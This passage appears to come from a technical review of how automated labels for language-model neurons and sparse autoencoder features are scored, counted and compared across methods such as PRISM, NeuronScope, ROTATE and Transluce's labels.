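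Ambiguous wording causes further problems. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain "related to", and others are phrased like "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". Huang and colleagues point out that a reader can't tell whether the latter includes question marks. When a neuron has several labels, the same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether they are distinct. For example, "pizza and related food items" may or may not overlap with a label about Italian food.

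### Newer work on checking the scores

Simulation is still the most common test. Feldhus and Kopf's 2025 survey lists eleven studies that use a simulator's correlation, more than use any other measure.

More recent checks mostly test features of sparse autoencoders rather than neurons, but they use many of the same scoring methods. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue that explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They test explanations on sentences that resemble the activating ones but don't activate the feature, which expose overly broad labels much better than random text does.

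Ma and colleagues also divide each explanation into components and refine it step by step. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues have a language model write several explanations of one feature and then design experiments to test them. Both approaches could help with neurons, but the explanations may be competing descriptions of one meaning rather than descriptions of different meanings. In that case, a good experiment should eliminate most of them.

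In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang set out what a good set of units for explaining a model would look like. They propose five criteria:

- No two units stand for the same concept.
- Every concept has a unit.
- Each unit stands for one concept.
- No unit goes unused.
- Only a few units are active on any one input.

The framework is for autoencoder features. Zhang and Wang argue that individual neurons fail as units because superposition puts several concepts on one neuron. Still, the framework's first two criteria correspond closely to distinctness and coverage in a set of neuron labels. It has no separate criterion for truth because it concerns what the units represent, not how someone has described them.

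Their main example shows how a test can miss half of a feature. The feature is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing neither. On a sample with neither, the label "Socrates" correctly predicts that the feature is inactive on every token, so it appears perfect although it leaves out Los Angeles.

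To avoid this, Zhang and Wang group a feature's inputs by low, medium or high activation. A language model reads the label and ranks three texts, one from each group, by how strongly they should activate the feature. Random guessing gives the right order 17% of the time. If the label is "Socrates" and the high-activation text mentions Los Angeles, the model has no reason to rank that text first, so leaving a meaning out of the label lowers the score.

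The ranking test scored the correct explanation above one that reversed high and medium activations for all 80 artificial features. A test that predicted activations on a fixed scale did so for 67, and tests based only on whether the feature was active did so for at most 22. Ranking is therefore promising for labels that describe different ranges of activation. It would still often miss a false theme that is rare in ordinary text, because the theme would seldom appear in any of the three texts.

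Zhang and Wang applied the test to features from more than 600 autoencoders. The quarter of features that contributed most to the total activation scored 61.8% on average, and the rest scored 64.1%. The gap is small, but it suggests that an average over all features can hide worse labels on the features that matter most.

They also found two features that were active on different words but had similar effects. One responded to "the" and the other to possessives such as "whose". The first was active on 316 tokens and the second on 57, with only seven tokens in common, yet adding either feature's output usually raised the score of the same test word. Whether labels for these two features count as distinct depends on whether the labels are meant to describe inputs or effects.

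A poor unit can also score well. According to *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), random baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, and fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. A test of multiple neuron labels needs a similar baseline, because a random direction can produce several neat labels too.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin checked how much each score in a widely used set of tests changes when researchers repeat the test, whether it agrees with known answers in artificial data, and whether it can tell better autoencoders from worse ones. Two scores failed more than one check. The same checks would be useful for rules that score sets of neuron labels.

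Human raters also make mistakes. Oikarinen and colleagues found that paid raters gave the wrong answer 13% of the time on images with known contents. If a concept appears in one image in 1,000, that error rate produces about 150 false matches for every true one. Adding labels makes false matches more likely. If a rater checked five labels separately and made independent mistakes, at least one label would seem to fit about half of the images that matched none of them.

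### Why the methods give different counts

Four methods have given labels to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and the number of labels or parts ranges from two to dozens.

| Method | Number per neuron | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| Transluce's labels | 2 labels | One for each polarity |
| PRISM | 5 labels | The number of clusters, fixed in advance |
| NeuronScope | 4.5 to 5.5 labels on average, depending on the layer | How GPT-4o writes and splits its drafts, and how the program clusters them |
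| ROTATE | Up to 50 channels for each set of weights, merged into 2 labels | The number of searches |

Transluce would give the invented neuron one label for its positive activations, even though these have two meanings, and would look for a separate pattern in its negative activations. PRISM would divide the texts about A and B into five groups. If the neuron gained a third meaning, there would still be one positive label from Transluce and five groups from PRISM.

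The similar counts from PRISM and NeuronScope don't show that Llama's neurons have about five meanings. PRISM would also give a Gemma neuron five labels, while NeuronScope gives the Gemma neurons it studied fewer than three. The samples also differ, because *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* used randomly chosen neurons and NeuronScope used the most often active ones.

Of the four, only NeuronScope can give different neurons different numbers of labels. But each group must contain at least two sentences, so a meaning that GPT-4o mentions only once can't form its own group.

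ROTATE's 50 searches have a technical justification. Avrahamy and colleagues report in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* that the channels from these searches, combined, closely reproduce the direction of a neuron's weights, with a cosine similarity above 0.95. This doesn't show that the neuron has 50 meanings, because almost any list of numbers can be rebuilt from enough pieces. Searching all three sets of weights in a gated neuron would give up to 150 channels.

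The similarity between labels doesn't give a reliable count either, because a feature's five labels can agree with each other and still be wrong. In the PRISM study, features from Gemma Scope had the most similar labels in every layer tested, which the researchers took as a sign that the features were monosemantic. Yet their labels had an average AUC of 0.43, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

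A better way to count labels would be to add them one at a time until the combined score on new text stops improving. For the invented neuron, the score would rise from 0.58 with "A" to 1 with "A" and "B". Another version of "A" would add nothing, and the false label would lower the score, so the count would be two. Researchers would still have to choose the smallest improvement that justifies another label, as Oikarinen and Weng did for image neurons. But the count would then depend on what the neuron does as well as on how the method divides it.

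Any such count would need testing. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) derives conditions that a reliable measure of polysemanticity must meet. It proves that limiting how much an autoencoder's features can mix concepts worsens the best achievable sparsity or reconstruction, and a good measure should reflect this tradeoff. Its tests covered autoencoders for Gemma and GPT-2, so they don't validate any of the label counts in the table.

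### Choosing a label for a new text

A set of labels is more useful with a rule for choosing between them. For Transluce's labels, the rule is the sign of the activation. This is simple and exact, but it requires running the model, and it doesn't help if activations of the same sign have several meanings.

The rule can also make useless labels look accurate. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on ten tokens and −5 on another ten, and both of its labels read "any text". If a test uses the activation's real sign to choose the label, it will predict 5 and −5 in the right places and score a perfect correlation. A fair test has to infer the sign from the labels and the text.

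For PRISM, the natural rule would be to compute a sentence embedding of the new text and find the nearest cluster, which needs only the text and the saved cluster centres. But this rule would assign every text to a cluster, including texts that don't activate the neuron. It would also give only one label to a long text that contains both A and B, because the embedding summarizes the whole text.

NeuronScope has no rule for choosing which label applies to a text, since it clusters sentences about the neuron and never assigns the original texts to those clusters. One option would be to run the simulator with each label and choose the label that gives the highest predicted activation, though overlapping labels would often tie.

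Liu and colleagues use a nearest-match rule for neuron 6025 in layer 5, assigning each sentence in GPT-4o's drafts to the most similar of three labels. They treat the mixture as evidence that the original explanations combine several meanings. The three labels are about accessing fields, keywords such as "Select" and "fields", and function names with their parameters. But these could easily be aspects of one kind of code, and the sentences would still divide among the labels because the rule assigns every sentence to one of them.

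At each token, ROTATE compares the MLP's input vector with each gate channel and chooses the best-aligned channel, so it can assign A and B separately within one text. However, it ignores how strongly each channel aligns with the neuron's weights. Suppose one channel has an alignment of 6 with the text and 0.1 with the weights, while another has alignments of 4 and 0.5. ROTATE chooses the first channel, although removing it would lower the gate reading by only 0.6, compared with 2 for the second. Multiplying the two alignments would identify the channel that contributes more.

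The rule doesn't work for the output weights. As Avrahamy and colleagues point out, a neuron uses all of its output channels whenever it is active, so no single channel describes its effect on a particular text.

### Whether different methods find the same meanings

Several studies have compared methods on the same neurons. Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's labels with Transluce's on 150 Llama neurons, and the PRISM study scored other methods' labels alongside its own. Oikarinen and colleagues made a similar comparison for image neurons. These comparisons show which labels scored better on a test, but none measured whether two methods found the same meanings in a neuron.

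A win in a direct comparison doesn't show whether two methods agree. They may have found the same meanings and described them at different levels of detail, or found different meanings that are both correct. A tie could also mean that both labels were wrong.

Liu and colleagues' small comparison of NeuronScope with Choi and colleagues' method includes neuron 10873 in layer 5 of Llama. Choi and colleagues' method gives this neuron one label about brand names and unique identifiers, with examples such as "homedepot", "RealEstate" and "NewYork". NeuronScope gives it three labels, about parts of compound words in domain names, brand names that blend two words, and terms in programming styles such as camel case, which uses capital letters to mark where words join. The methods seem to agree on the general pattern but not on how many meanings it contains. The single label "words joined without a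 space" might cover all of these examples.

Researchers could measure agreement by recording which label each method assigns to each of the same 1,000 active tokens for a neuron. Suppose one method divides concept A's tokens into three groups and concept B's into two, while another makes one group for each concept. The methods produce different numbers of groups, but both separate A from B, because every group from the first method fits inside a group from the second. If each of the five groups instead contained both A and B tokens, the methods would disagree about the neuron's meanings, even if all their labels scored well.
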